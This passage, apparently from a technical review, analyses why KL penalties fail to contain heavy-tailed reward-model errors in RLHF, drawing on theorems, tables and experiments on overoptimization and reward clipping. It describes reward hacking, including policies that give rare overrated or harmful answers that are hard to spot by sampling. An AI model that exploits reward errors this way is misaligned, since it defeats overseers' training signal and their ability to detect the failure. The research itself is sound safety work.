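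The same construction fails for light-tailed errors. With c again equal to 10, the mean rises by about 10 for the exponential and normal errors.

| Threshold t | KL with a Pareto error | KL with an exponential error | KL with a normal error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 9.9 | 5,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.0024 | 10 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10 | 5,000,000 |

For an exponential error with mean 1, the logarithm in step 3 is exactly t, which cancels the t in c/t and leaves a divergence of about c. For a normal error it is about t²/2, so the divergence grows with t. (Shifting the whole normal distribution is a cheaper way to raise its mean by 10, but even that takes 50 nats.)

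The mean can rise by more than 15. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this by raising the chance of an error above t to 1/t^0.8 instead of c/t. With the Pareto error and a threshold t of ten billion, the mean then rises by about 150, with a KL divergence of 0.0000005 nats. As t grows, the mean goes to infinity and the divergence goes to zero.

### From rewards to text

Theorem 3 shows that a language model, which assigns probabilities one token at a time, can produce the distribution of rewards that Theorem 1 calls for. The proof constructs a new distribution over complete texts by multiplying the probability of every text that scores above t by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. Because the factor depends only on the score, the divergence between the new and original distributions over texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. The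 policy then gives each next token its probability under the new distribution, given the text so far.

This works because adding a token to a text has only one possible result and the reward depends only on the finished text. An agent acting in the world has less control over the results of its actions. For example, a policy can make the agent more likely to buy a lottery ticket, but it can't make the ticket more likely to win. For such an agent, the argument needs plans whose *expected* rewards are heavy-tailed under β, since rewards that are heavy-tailed only because of luck are not enough.

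### Why no penalty weight is high enough

If the reward error X is heavy-tailed and true utility V is light-tailed, the proxy reward U = V + X is also heavy-tailed, because V is very rarely extreme enough to cancel a large error. The penalized objective E[U] − λ KL(π‖β) then has no maximum, because for any λ, some policies make E[U] arbitrarily large while keeping the KL penalty arbitrarily small.

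Raising λ doesn't help. At λ = 1,000, the policy in the first row of the Pareto table gains 15 in reward and loses 151 to the penalty. With a threshold of 100,000, the penalty for the same gain is 2.4, and with a threshold of a million it is 0.3. A larger λ makes exploiting the smaller, more frequent errors a net loss, but exploiting the larger, rarer ones still yields a net gain.

The formula for the optimum also no longer defines a policy when U is heavy-tailed, because the factor Z = E_β[e^(U/λ)] is infinite at every λ. A hard KL limit doesn't fix this, because policies within any limit above zero can have arbitrarily high expected reward. Adjusting λ during training to hold the divergence at a target is no safer, because these policies can stay below any target.

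### What happens to true utility

By Theorem 2, if V is light-tailed under β, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the mean of V can rise, and the largest possible rise goes to zero as the divergence does. For a normal V with standard deviation 1, the square-root bound for sub-Gaussian quantities limits this rise to 0.55 at 0.15 nats and 0.02 at 0.0003 nats, although the mean error has risen by 15 in both cases.

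Corollary 1 combines the theorems. If V is light-tailed and reward errors make U heavy-tailed, there are policies whose divergence from β goes to zero and whose proxy reward goes to infinity, while their true utility approaches a value no higher than β's. V and X don't need to be independent for this to hold.

This is catastrophic Goodhart, though the name can mislead because the failure isn't always harmful. Optimization brings almost no benefit, so developers would have spent a great deal on training to get a model about as useful as the one they started with. In the last row of the Pareto table, the policy behaves almost exactly like β in 99,999 answers out of 100,000 and gives a vastly overrated answer in the remaining one. If β is safe and the overrated answer is merely useless, no one is harmed. People who only read samples of the model's output would have trouble noticing the failure.

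### When harm is heavy-tailed

Theorem 2 also guarantees that true utility won't fall far, but only if V's lower tail is light too, meaning that extremely bad outcomes are sufficiently rare under β. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an earlier forum post on the same result, warns that if V is heavy-tailed, V's mean "could even go to minus infinity".

We can apply Theorem 1 to harm itself, although Kwa and colleagues do not state the result in this form. Let H be the harm that an action does, and suppose it is never negative and has a finite mean under β. If H is heavy-tailed under β, then for any M and any ε > 0 there is a policy within ε nats of β whose expected harm exceeds M.

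The figures in the Pareto table still hold if H replaces X. With a KL divergence from β of 0.0003 nats, the policy raises expected harm from 1.5 to 16.5. It does more than a million units of harm once in 100,000 actions, whereas β does so once in 10¹⁸. Over a million actions, the policy would cause about ten such disasters, which people would almost never cause.

Expected harm can even be infinite. Suppose a policy follows β 99.9 percent of the time and otherwise chooses actions so that the chance of harm above x is 1/x, which makes expected harm infinite. Its divergence from β is less than 0.001 nats. In *What's in a ball?*, Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) prove a general version for models of financial loss. Any KL limit around a heavy-tailed model, however small, allows some model with infinite expected loss.

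According to *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (2021), if the reference has a power-law tail, the worst-case chance of exceeding x under a KL limit shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln x. *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis* (2016) also finds that worst-case tails under a KL limit shrink much more slowly than the reference's tail. With the Pareto harm and a limit of 0.01 nats, a policy can do more than a million units of harm in about 3 of every 10,000 actions, and more than a trillion units in about 1.4 of every 10,000.

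A KL limit permits these policies, but an optimizer favors them only if the proxy rewards them. That happens when the proxy overrates harmful actions roughly in proportion to the harm. For example, a trading agent might be able to make any loss appear in the accounts as an equal profit. A trade that loses H then has a true value V of −H but a proxy reward of H, an error of 2H. Among these trades, the largest loss gets the highest proxy reward.

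Heavy-tailed harm is an ordinary assumption. Kruse and colleagues note that the lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed, is the default for describing losses under the main European insurance rules and international banking rules. They add that one can seldom tell from limited data which kind of heavy tail a quantity has. Developers would have at least as much trouble showing that the harm in ordinary human behavior is light-tailed.

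### What the quantilizer keeps and what it loses

A quantilizer's bound does not depend on how heavy the tail of harm is. If expected harm under β is 1.5, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 has an expected harm of at most 1,500. For the Pareto harm, the true worst case is only 15, because the most harmful thousandth of β's actions each do at least 10 units of harm and average 15. Risk analysts call this average over the worst cases the conditional value at risk. Kruse and colleagues show that it is the worst case under any cap on the density ratio, because a cap lets a policy increase the probability of the reference's tail events by at most a constant factor.

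The quantilizer's gains are less secure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens when someone keeps only the top fraction of options as ranked by a measure, which is also how a quantilizer works. In one of their cases the true goal lies between 0 and 1, and the measure adds an independent error with a power-law tail. As the fraction shrinks, the average value of the goal first rises, then drops sharply, and ends where it started. The options at the very top are there because of their errors, and an error says nothing about the goal. (Kwa and colleagues prove a similar result for selection above a reward threshold.)

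For this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how selective one should be. Even when the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99, keeping less than the top 14 percent of options can be counterproductive. Safely keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. This limit assumes that the goal is bounded. In an example with a similarly accurate measure where the goal also had a power-law tail, the goal began to decline only when selection reached about one option in four million.

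El-Mhamdi and Hoang distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Their Theorem 6 is an extreme example of the strong form. The goal is never positive, and bad values become exponentially rarer as they get worse. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but its tail is slightly thicker where the goal is worse. Even so, as the selected fraction shrinks toward zero, the goal's average among the selected options goes to minus infinity.

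At any fixed q the harm is limited, and in this example it grows slowly as q shrinks. The average harm is 1 under β and at most 7.9 under a quantilizer with q = 0.001. But the example shows that the usual checks on a reward model, such as its average error and the spread of its errors, would not reveal which outcomes extreme optimization favors.

### Real rewards have a maximum

In practice, texts have limited length, so any reward for them has a highest value and the penalized objective has a finite maximum. The policy that achieves this maximum may still be bad.

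Suppose the largest possible error is a million, and answers with this error have a total probability of 10⁻¹⁸ under β. All other answers have no error. True utility is normal with standard deviation 1, and the overrated answers have average true utility. Under a KL limit of 1 nat, a policy optimized only for true utility could raise it by 1.41. The policy with the highest proxy reward instead produces an overrated answer 2.7 percent of the time and raises true utility by 0.00004. The exploit is much more frequent here than in Theorem 1 because the error has a hard maximum, so the optimizer can no longer replace a frequent error with a rarer and larger one.

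Kwa and colleagues themselves raise another objection. The low-KL failures are only one family of high-scoring policies, and the theorems don't establish that training will end up with one of them. Under a plain penalty, they think it more likely that reward and divergence both grow without limit, in which case true utility might grow too. But when developers cap the divergence or adjust λ to hold it at a target, they expect true utility to end up near β's, because once an exploit yields enough proxy reward, giving up some quality to make room for it loses very little of that reward. In the example, each nat of divergence used on the exploit adds about 26,000 units of proxy reward, so almost none of the divergence is left for improving quality.

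### Would training find the exploit?

An answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ is too unlikely to turn up by chance during training. In the comments on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a reader objected that a policy could learn such answers only if training sampled some of them, and that their rewards would then be easy to spot as outliers. Kwa accepted the criticism and changed the post to say that detection could be difficult, rather than that it could be impossible. Kwa still worries about future systems that optimize well even in situations they never met in training, and whose reasoning people can't inspect.

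The objection is strong when an exploit is isolated, like a password that earns a huge reward only if every character is right. It is much weaker when a partial exploit earns a partial reward, because training can then approach the extreme in small steps. Kwa and colleagues tested such a case by training Pythia 1B, a small open language model, on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software automatically adjusted the KL penalty to hold the divergence near a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than normal. Later its answers were full of the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion, even though answers were limited to 256 tokens.

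This shows that over-optimization can happen despite an adaptive KL penalty, but the later answers don't resemble the policies in the proof, which write ordinary text nearly all the time. Anyone watching the reward would also have noticed it. According to the paper, the result depends on the training settings, and clipping the reward would have prevented the over-optimization.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model and used a stronger reward model to judge the results. To make the training rewards heavy-tailed, they raised each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power and kept its sign. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the training reward generally kept rising, but the stronger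 model's score rose and then collapsed.

Raising scores to a power doesn't change how the answers rank, so a quantilizer or best-of-N would choose the same answers as before. The KL-penalized model changed its behavior because the highest scores had become much larger. But Zhang and colleagues kept λ at 1 throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a heavier penalty would have prevented the collapse.

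They also looked at heavy tails that nobody had added on purpose. A model trained to attack a reward model sent it raw token sequences, many of which can be nonsense as text. Under a KL penalty, the attacked reward model's scores developed a thicker upper tail than a normal distribution, and a second reward model's scores for the same answers rose and then fell. This is only suggestive, because a tail thicker than a normal distribution's may still be light, as an exponential distribution's is. But it does indicate that optimization can find extreme errors that ordinary samples from β would miss.

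### Clipping the reward

The simplest remedy is to bound each answer's reward above and below. If rewards span a range of B, the density ratio at the optimum under a KL penalty, e^(U/λ)/Z, is at most e^(B/λ). The penalty then gives the same kind of guarantee as a quantilizer with q = e^(−B/λ), and the guarantee covers heavy-tailed harm. The guarantee weakens as B/λ grows. With a range of 1 and λ = 0.5, no answer becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as under β. The factor rises to 22,000 at λ = 0.1 and to about 10⁴³ at λ = 0.01, where the bound no longer gives any protection.

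The bound on reward has to apply to each answer rather than to the average. If developers stop giving credit only once the average reward is high enough, a policy can reach that average with the smallest KL penalty by very rarely giving an answer that exploits an enormous reward error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that under such an objective, all near-optimal policies have about the same true utility as β.

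*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of bounding rewards while training a two-billion-parameter model. A fixed ceiling and the paper's own method both reduced reward hacking. The paper's method subtracts the score of a reference answer and passes the result through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at 0 and 1. The table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to those of the model before reinforcement learning, adjusted for length.

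| Treatment of the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0% |
| Rescaled to the range seen so far | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping to the running mean probably failed because the upper limit rose with the model's average score as the model learned to exploit the reward.

Clipping also discards information, sometimes the information that matters most. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits really are heavy-tailed. If its reward can't go below −1, it has no reason to prefer a modest loss to a ruinous one once both are past the floor. They contrast this with Atari games, where researchers routinely clip each change in score to between −1 and 1 because the score isn't what they ultimately care about. A ceiling without a floor would preserve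 the difference between losses and still limit the reward for overrated actions, but it would make the agent indifferent between profits above the ceiling. It also wouldn't correct a ruinous loss mistakenly recorded as a profit.

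## When light-tailed error is safe, and when it is not

Heavy-tailed reward errors can make a KL penalty useless, but Kwa and colleagues prove that light-tailed errors are largely safe if the reward error X is independent of true utility V. Independence means that an answer's quality gives no information about how badly the proxy misjudges it. Without independence, light tails guarantee very little. A single bounded error can ruin the optimized policy if the reference model β is also wrong about the same action.

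### What independence guarantees

Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues concerns the KL penalty. If V and X are both light-tailed under β and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected true utility goes to infinity as the penalty weight λ falls toward zero.

The optimal policy multiplies each answer's probability under β by a factor proportional to e^(U/λ), which equals e^(V/λ) times e^(X/λ). If V and X are independent under β, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V. The policy then has the same distribution of V as if it had optimized true utility directly with the same λ, although the error increases its KL divergence from β. For example, if V is normal with standard deviation 1, its mean rises by 1/λ, which is 1 at λ = 1 and 10 at λ = 0.1.

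This argument holds only if the error's tails are lighter than every exponential, as a normal distribution's are. If X is exponential with mean 1, the average of e^(X/λ) is infinite when λ is 1 or less, so no optimal policy exists for those values of λ. While λ is above 1, the mean of V rises by at most 1.

Theorems 5 and 6 replace the penalty with a threshold. They describe what happens to the average of V when an agent samples from β but keeps only answers with a proxy reward of at least t. Such an agent is a quantilizer whose q is the chance that an answer from β passes the threshold. Both theorems assume independence.

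- Under Theorem 6, if X has tails lighter than every exponential (with a mild regularity condition) and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, the average of V goes to infinity as t grows.
- Under Theorem 5, if X is subexponential and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average of V returns to its average under β. Subexponential is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed, but lognormal and Pareto distributions both qualify.

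The table shows the average of V when V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Error, independent of V | Threshold 10 | Threshold 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 5.1 | 50 | infinite |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Pareto, exceeding x with chance 1/x³ | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0 |

With a normal error, the most likely way to score 100 is about 50 of utility plus 50 of error, because reaching 100 through either one alone would take a far more extreme value. With a Pareto error, an error above 99 is only 3 percent more likely than one above 100, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about utility. Neither theorem covers the exponential error, which is light-tailed but still limits how much selection can raise utility.

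Kwa and colleagues also simulated best-of-N with independent V and X, for N up to 65,536. With a normal error, V rose throughout. With lognormal and Student-t errors, which are heavy-tailed, V rose and then fell, and the decline usually began at an N between 100 and 1,000. With an extremely heavy-tailed Lévy error, V never rose significantly above zero.

### Why Theorem 4 needs independence

The printed statement of Theorem 4 leaves out the assumption that X and V are independent, and without it the theorem is false. Suppose X = −2V. Then U = V − 2V = −V, so the proxy ranks every answer in reverse. If V is normal, X is normal too, and all the printed conditions hold. But the optimal policy's mean utility is −1/λ, which goes to minus infinity as the penalty weakens.

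The omission looks accidental. Theorems 4 to 6 require independence, according to the paper's discussion, and the earlier forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* puts the theorem under a heading that includes this assumption.

Some kinds of dependence are harmless. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a V and X that are jointly normal with mean zero. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X, and c their covariance. For a high threshold t, the average utility of the selected answers is approximately

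t (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

They assume that V varies more than X (a > b), which makes this positive whatever the correlation between V and X. The case X = −2V violates the assumption, since the error has four times the variance of the utility, and the formula correctly gives −t. More generally, a + c is the covariance between V and the proxy U, so under joint normality utility keeps rising whenever V and U are positively correlated.

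But joint normality is a strong assumption because it implies that the error's spread is the same for good and bad answers. There is little reason to expect this of a reward model. A participant in the discussion of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* calls independence "pretty unrealistic" and sees no obvious way to weaken that assumption.

The independence assumption makes more sense for the negative results. *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a related forum post, focuses on regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on a noisy measure partly selects for the noise. Other researchers had already shown that optimizing one goal can damage another, and the post's discussion describes failure as more interesting when the error is independent of the goal. Independence therefore makes Theorem 5 more worrying, because even noise that looks harmless can make selection fail, but it makes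 Theorems 4 and 6 less reassuring.

Some evidence also suggests that errors are not independent in practice. Kwa and colleagues note that Gao and colleagues saw true performance fall as they optimized against small reward models. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, and under Theorem 4 performance shouldn't fall this way if errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues favor the explanation that answers with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike, but they acknowledge that the reward models might instead have heavy tails that nobody has found.

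### When utility has a maximum

Real utility is often bounded. For example, a program either passes its tests or fails them. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out what best-of-N achieves as N grows when utility is bounded and the error is independent of utility.

Whether light-tailed error is safe depends on how quickly its probability density falls far out in the upper tail. Let h be the limiting rate at which the logarithm of the density falls per unit of error. Gui and colleagues state in Theorem 3.3 that, as N grows, the expected utility of best-of-N approaches the average utility under β with the weight of each utility level r multiplied by e^(hr). This is the same weighting as in the KL optimum, with h in place of 1/λ.

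- For normal errors h is infinite, so only the highest utility keeps any weight.
- For Laplace errors with scale b, h is 1/b. (A Laplace distribution is an exponential distribution extended in both directions.) Utility approaches a plateau between its average and its maximum.
- For heavy-tailed errors such as Student-t, h is zero, and utility returns to its average.

Suppose an answer is equally likely to be good (utility 1) or bad (utility 0), and its score is its utility plus an error. An answer with score s is then either good with an error of s − 1 or bad with an error of s. The chance that it is good depends on how much more likely an error of s − 1 is than an error of s.

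| Score | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Laplace error, scale 1 | Student-t error, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 98.9% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | 100% | 73% | 51% |
| Limit | 100% | 73% | 50% |

With a Laplace error of scale 1, the smaller error is e times as likely as the larger one for any score of at least 1, so the chance of a good answer is e/(1 + e), or 0.73. With a KL penalty, an optimum exists only for λ above 1, and the chance of a good answer rises toward the same limit of 0.73 as λ falls toward 1.

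Gui and colleagues also prove that best-of-N doesn't get worse as N grows if the error is normal, Laplace or any other kind whose log-density never curves upward. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually gets worse. In the even-odds example, they calculate that the best N is 5 for a Student-t error with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. Making the error three times as large barely changes the best N, but it reduces the gain from selection at that N.

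### Why a good test record does not rule out a later decline

The advantage of best-of-N over a random answer can decline extremely slowly. For a Student-t error with ν degrees of freedom, it eventually shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/ν), so halving it takes eight times as many samples when ν is 3, but about a billion times as many when ν is 30. In simulations by Gui and colleagues, best-of-N with ν = 30 was still improving at N = 512.

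A very small heavy-tailed component eventually has the same effect as a large one. Suppose a reward model's errors are normal except on one in a million answers, where they are heavy-tailed. As N grows, the chance that best-of-N picks a good answer in the even-odds example approaches 50 percent, rather than the 100 percent it would approach if all the errors were normal. But at N = 1,000, the heavy-tailed component can change that chance by at most a tenth of a percentage point, because only about one in 1,000 sets of 1,000 samples contains an affected answer.

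Gui and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no best-of-N curve measured up to some N can rule out a later return to the average. The practical advice is to use no more samples than the test covered, which is easy for best-of-N. The advice is harder to follow for reinforcement learning, because a policy 10 nats from β corresponds to a best-of-N with about 60,000 samples, and the KL policy can make rare answers far more likely than that best-of-N could.

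### Errors that depend on utility

Kwa and colleagues show by example that an unbiased, light-tailed error isn't enough for safety. Let utility V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. When V lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2; otherwise it is zero. The proxy is right on average at every level of utility, and exactly right about the best answers.

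Even so, nearly all answers that score above 10 are ordinary ones with large errors, so selecting for a high score doesn't find the best answers. Without error, an answer scores 10 only if its V is 10, which happens about once in 10²³ draws. It is far more likely that an ordinary answer reaches that score through an error of about 9 or 10, which is four and a half to five standard deviations.

The average utility approaches 1 as the threshold grows. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, which appears to be a mistake. Among the ordinary answers, those with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, and this advantage grows with the threshold. The average is 0.57 at a threshold of 10 and 0.96 at 100. Their conclusion still holds, because with an independent error of the same size the average would be 20 at a threshold of 100 and would keep rising.

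The result is worse if the noisiest answers are bad ones. In Proposition 3.4 of Gui and colleagues, utility is bounded and the error is normal, with a standard deviation that depends on the utility. If one utility level has the largest standard deviation, best-of-N converges to that level as N grows. If that level is below average, best-of-N ends up worse than choosing at random.

In the even-odds example, suppose that good answers have errors with a standard deviation of 1 and bad answers have errors with a standard deviation of 2. An answer that scores 1 is good 69 percent of the time. At a score of 3 this falls to 45 percent, and at a score of 5 to 1.5 percent. This happens because the log-probability of a large normal error falls with the square of its size, at a rate set by the standard deviation. A difference in utility only shifts the error by a fixed amount, which matters less as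 the score rises. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which the error tail is slightly thicker where the goal is worse, has a similar cause.

Gui and colleagues consider a proxy that multiplies true utility by a random factor, so its errors are proportional to the stakes. If the worst outcome is larger in magnitude than the best one, best-of-N converges to the worst outcome. Many consequential decisions are like this, because an agent can usually destroy much more in one action than it can create. This failure may not show up in ordinary accuracy figures. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

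Dependence between the error and the goal can reverse the usual rule that heavier error tails are worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the goal is never negative and large errors occur mostly where it is close to zero. At a threshold of 100, the average value of the goal is about 10⁻⁴ if the error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and about 10⁻⁸ if that probability is 1/x⁴. The average is lower with the lighter tail because an error that large is then stronger evidence of a bad outcome.

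Optimizing a proxy reward can lower true reward even when the proxy's error has no tails. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) computes best-of-N exactly for a small, finite set of outputs with bounded rewards. True reward starts at 0.31, rises to about 0.68 as N grows, and then falls toward 0.10 as selection concentrates on one overrated output. With another proxy, which most overrates an already common output, true reward falls from the start.

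### A small error in both models

So far, each example has assumed that β is an accurate model of human behavior. Suppose now that people never take a certain action, but β gives it a probability of one in a million. The action is worth no more than ordinary actions, which all have a proxy reward of 0, but the proxy overrates it and gives it 14. With λ = 1, the odds of this action under the KL optimum are

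0.000001 × e^14 ≈ 1.2 to 1,

so the optimized policy takes it about 55 percent of the time. The policy is 6.9 nats from β and infinitely far from the trusted policy τ.

The problem arises only when both models are wrong about the action. If β were exactly zero, the policy would never take the action, however much the proxy overrated it. If the proxy were accurate, the policy would take it about one time in a million. Because the policy depends only on β and the proxy reward, it would take the action just as often if the action also did serious harm that the proxy did not reflect.

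The error takes only two values, 0 and 14, so it is not heavy-tailed. Its mean under β is 0.000014 and its standard deviation is 0.014, so the reward model would look nearly perfect in any ordinary test. β would also look nearly perfect, because its own mistake adds only a millionth of a nat to its training loss.

The table shows how often the policy takes the action for other combinations of errors, still with λ = 1.

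| Probability under β | Overrated by 14 | Overrated by 21 | Overrated by 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 55% | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.1% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 59% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At λ = 1, overrating the action by 7 more units cancels a thousandfold improvement in β. Only the ratio of the reward error to λ matters, so an error of 1.4 at λ = 0.1 has the same effect as an error of 14 at λ = 1. Capping the reward at 7 with λ = 1 would reduce the chance of the action from 55 percent to 0.1 percent. A quantilizer with the same divergence from β, 6.9 nats, would take the action at most about 0.1 percent of the time without a cap on the reward.

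### Why the two errors are likely to coincide

The example requires β and the proxy to be wrong about the same action. This is less of a coincidence than it seems, because the answers that people compare usually come from the reference model, so a behavior that β rarely produces also rarely appears in the reward model's training data.

With 100,000 pairs, people judge 200,000 answers. The chance that at least one of them shows a given one-in-a-million behavior is about 18 percent, so the reward model usually has to extrapolate from more ordinary answers.

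More data solves only part of this problem. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model usually can't represent human preferences exactly. Even with unlimited comparisons, training gives the best approximation for the initial policy's answers, which is generally not the best one for the optimized policy's answers. In a two-dimensional example with a very small network, the reward model ranked the initial policy's actions accurately, but its accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed during optimization. The true reward rose at first and then fell.

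Their remedy is to retrain the reward model during reinforcement learning, giving more weight to existing comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. They also move the KL reference to the latest policy. On a summarization task with a one-billion-parameter model, the two changes together raised the win rate against reference summaries from 60 percent to 72 percent in a single run. Moving the reference without correcting the reward model achieved 68 percent, so the correction may account for only 4 of the 12 percentage points gained. Reweighting also can't supply judgments about behavior that never appeared in the comparisons.

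β may leave a little probability on a great many strange behaviors. Not all of them are overrated, but the optimizer needs only a few that are. Suppose β gives each of 10,000 such behaviors a probability of one in a million, so that together they make up only 1 percent of β. Suppose also that the reward model's errors on them are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4. On average, about two of the behaviors would then be overrated by 14 or more, even though the errors are unbiased and light-tailed.

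### Whether training reaches the optimum

The 55 percent figure describes the best policy under the penalized objective, and real training may stop well short of that policy. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, over a limited time, reward errors on sufficiently improbable outputs have almost no effect on policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. In the paper's simplified model, this holds even if the algorithm computes exact gradients, which don't require sampling the rare output.

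In the simplest version of the model, each output has its own parameter, and training raises it at a rate equal to the output's current probability times its reward advantage over the average. For an overrated output with a probability of one in a million and an advantage of 14, that rate is 0.000014. For an output with a probability of 10 percent and an advantage of 1, it is 0.1, about 7,000 times as high. Training would therefore produce ordinary improvements long before it began to favor the overrated output.

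This is a serious objection to treating the optimum as a forecast, but the guarantee weakens as training continues, because the initial probability that counts as safely small shrinks exponentially with training time. Outputs in a real network also share parameters, so rewarding a common behavior can make a related rare one more likely, an effect that Shang and colleagues include in their equations.

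Their experiments with language models of up to three billion parameters also give the idea only limited support. They tried to predict which of 13 reward models would produce the best results after reinforcement learning. Giving less weight to a reward model's mistakes on improbable answers did not consistently improve the predictions.

Best-of-N works without gradients, but it can select the overrated action only if it samples that action. It would need about 700,000 samples to choose the one-in-a-million action half the time. A method that searches directly for high-scoring answers under a KL penalty has no such limit, and the 55 percent figure becomes more relevant as the method gets closer to the true optimum.

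## What measurements of reward models show

Whether a KL penalty can contain a reward model's errors depends on how heavy-tailed those errors are and whether the largest ones fall on bad answers. Researchers have measured both, mostly on open models that are small by current standards.

### True reward rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the classic measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human judgments are expensive, they instead treated the score from a six-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each small reward model, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning.

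The small model's score kept rising with optimization, but the gold reward rose at first and later fell. Two simple curves fit the gold reward well. Let d be the square root of KL(π‖β), let R be the gain in gold reward, and let a and b be fitted constants. Then

R = d (a − b d) for best-of-N,

R = d (a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

On the best-of-N curve, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at d = a/b, which is four times as many nats. On the reinforcement learning curve, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times as many nats as the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats. (The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to β, where its slope is infinite.)

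Larger reward models had a smaller b, so true reward fell more slowly. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N to produce the same amount of optimization or overoptimization. A limit of 10 nats can therefore allow much more optimization with best-of-N than with reinforcement learning.

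A less well-known finding of theirs is that gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the weight of the KL penalty. The penalty therefore had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. It raised the small model's score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve gold reward, so they turned it off for all their other experiments. They caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

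### What later work changed

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in methods that train a language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the resulting win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline.

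The divergence at which overoptimization starts now looks less predictable than it did in 2022. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, with a bonus for varied output instead of a KL penalty. The middle size overoptimized severely at divergences where the smaller and larger ones did not.

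Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The largest gain in gold reward grew roughly with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. They also prove, for normally distributed gold rewards, that the gain cannot exceed

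σ √(2 min[K, ln(1 + 2pM)]),

where σ is the standard deviation of gold reward, K is the KL limit and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes roughly ln(pM), further divergence adds nothing to this bound. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats.

The rule is useful, but there is little evidence for its exact form. For the smallest reward model, a plain ln M fitted almost as well as the rule (an R² of 0.990 against 0.992). The experiments also selected from or reweighted 8,192 sampled responses per prompt, so they were unlikely to detect an exploit that β produces once in a million tries.

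Repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback also slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the last, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026). Gao's curve predicts a similar pattern. If k rounds divide the total distance d equally and the constants stay the same, the final gold reward is b d ln k higher than with one round. Going from one round to two then adds as much as going from ten to twenty.

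### Testing reward models for heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for the heavy tails that their theorems require. They tested Starling 7B-alpha, a medium-sized open reward model, and a smaller one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an open chatbot.

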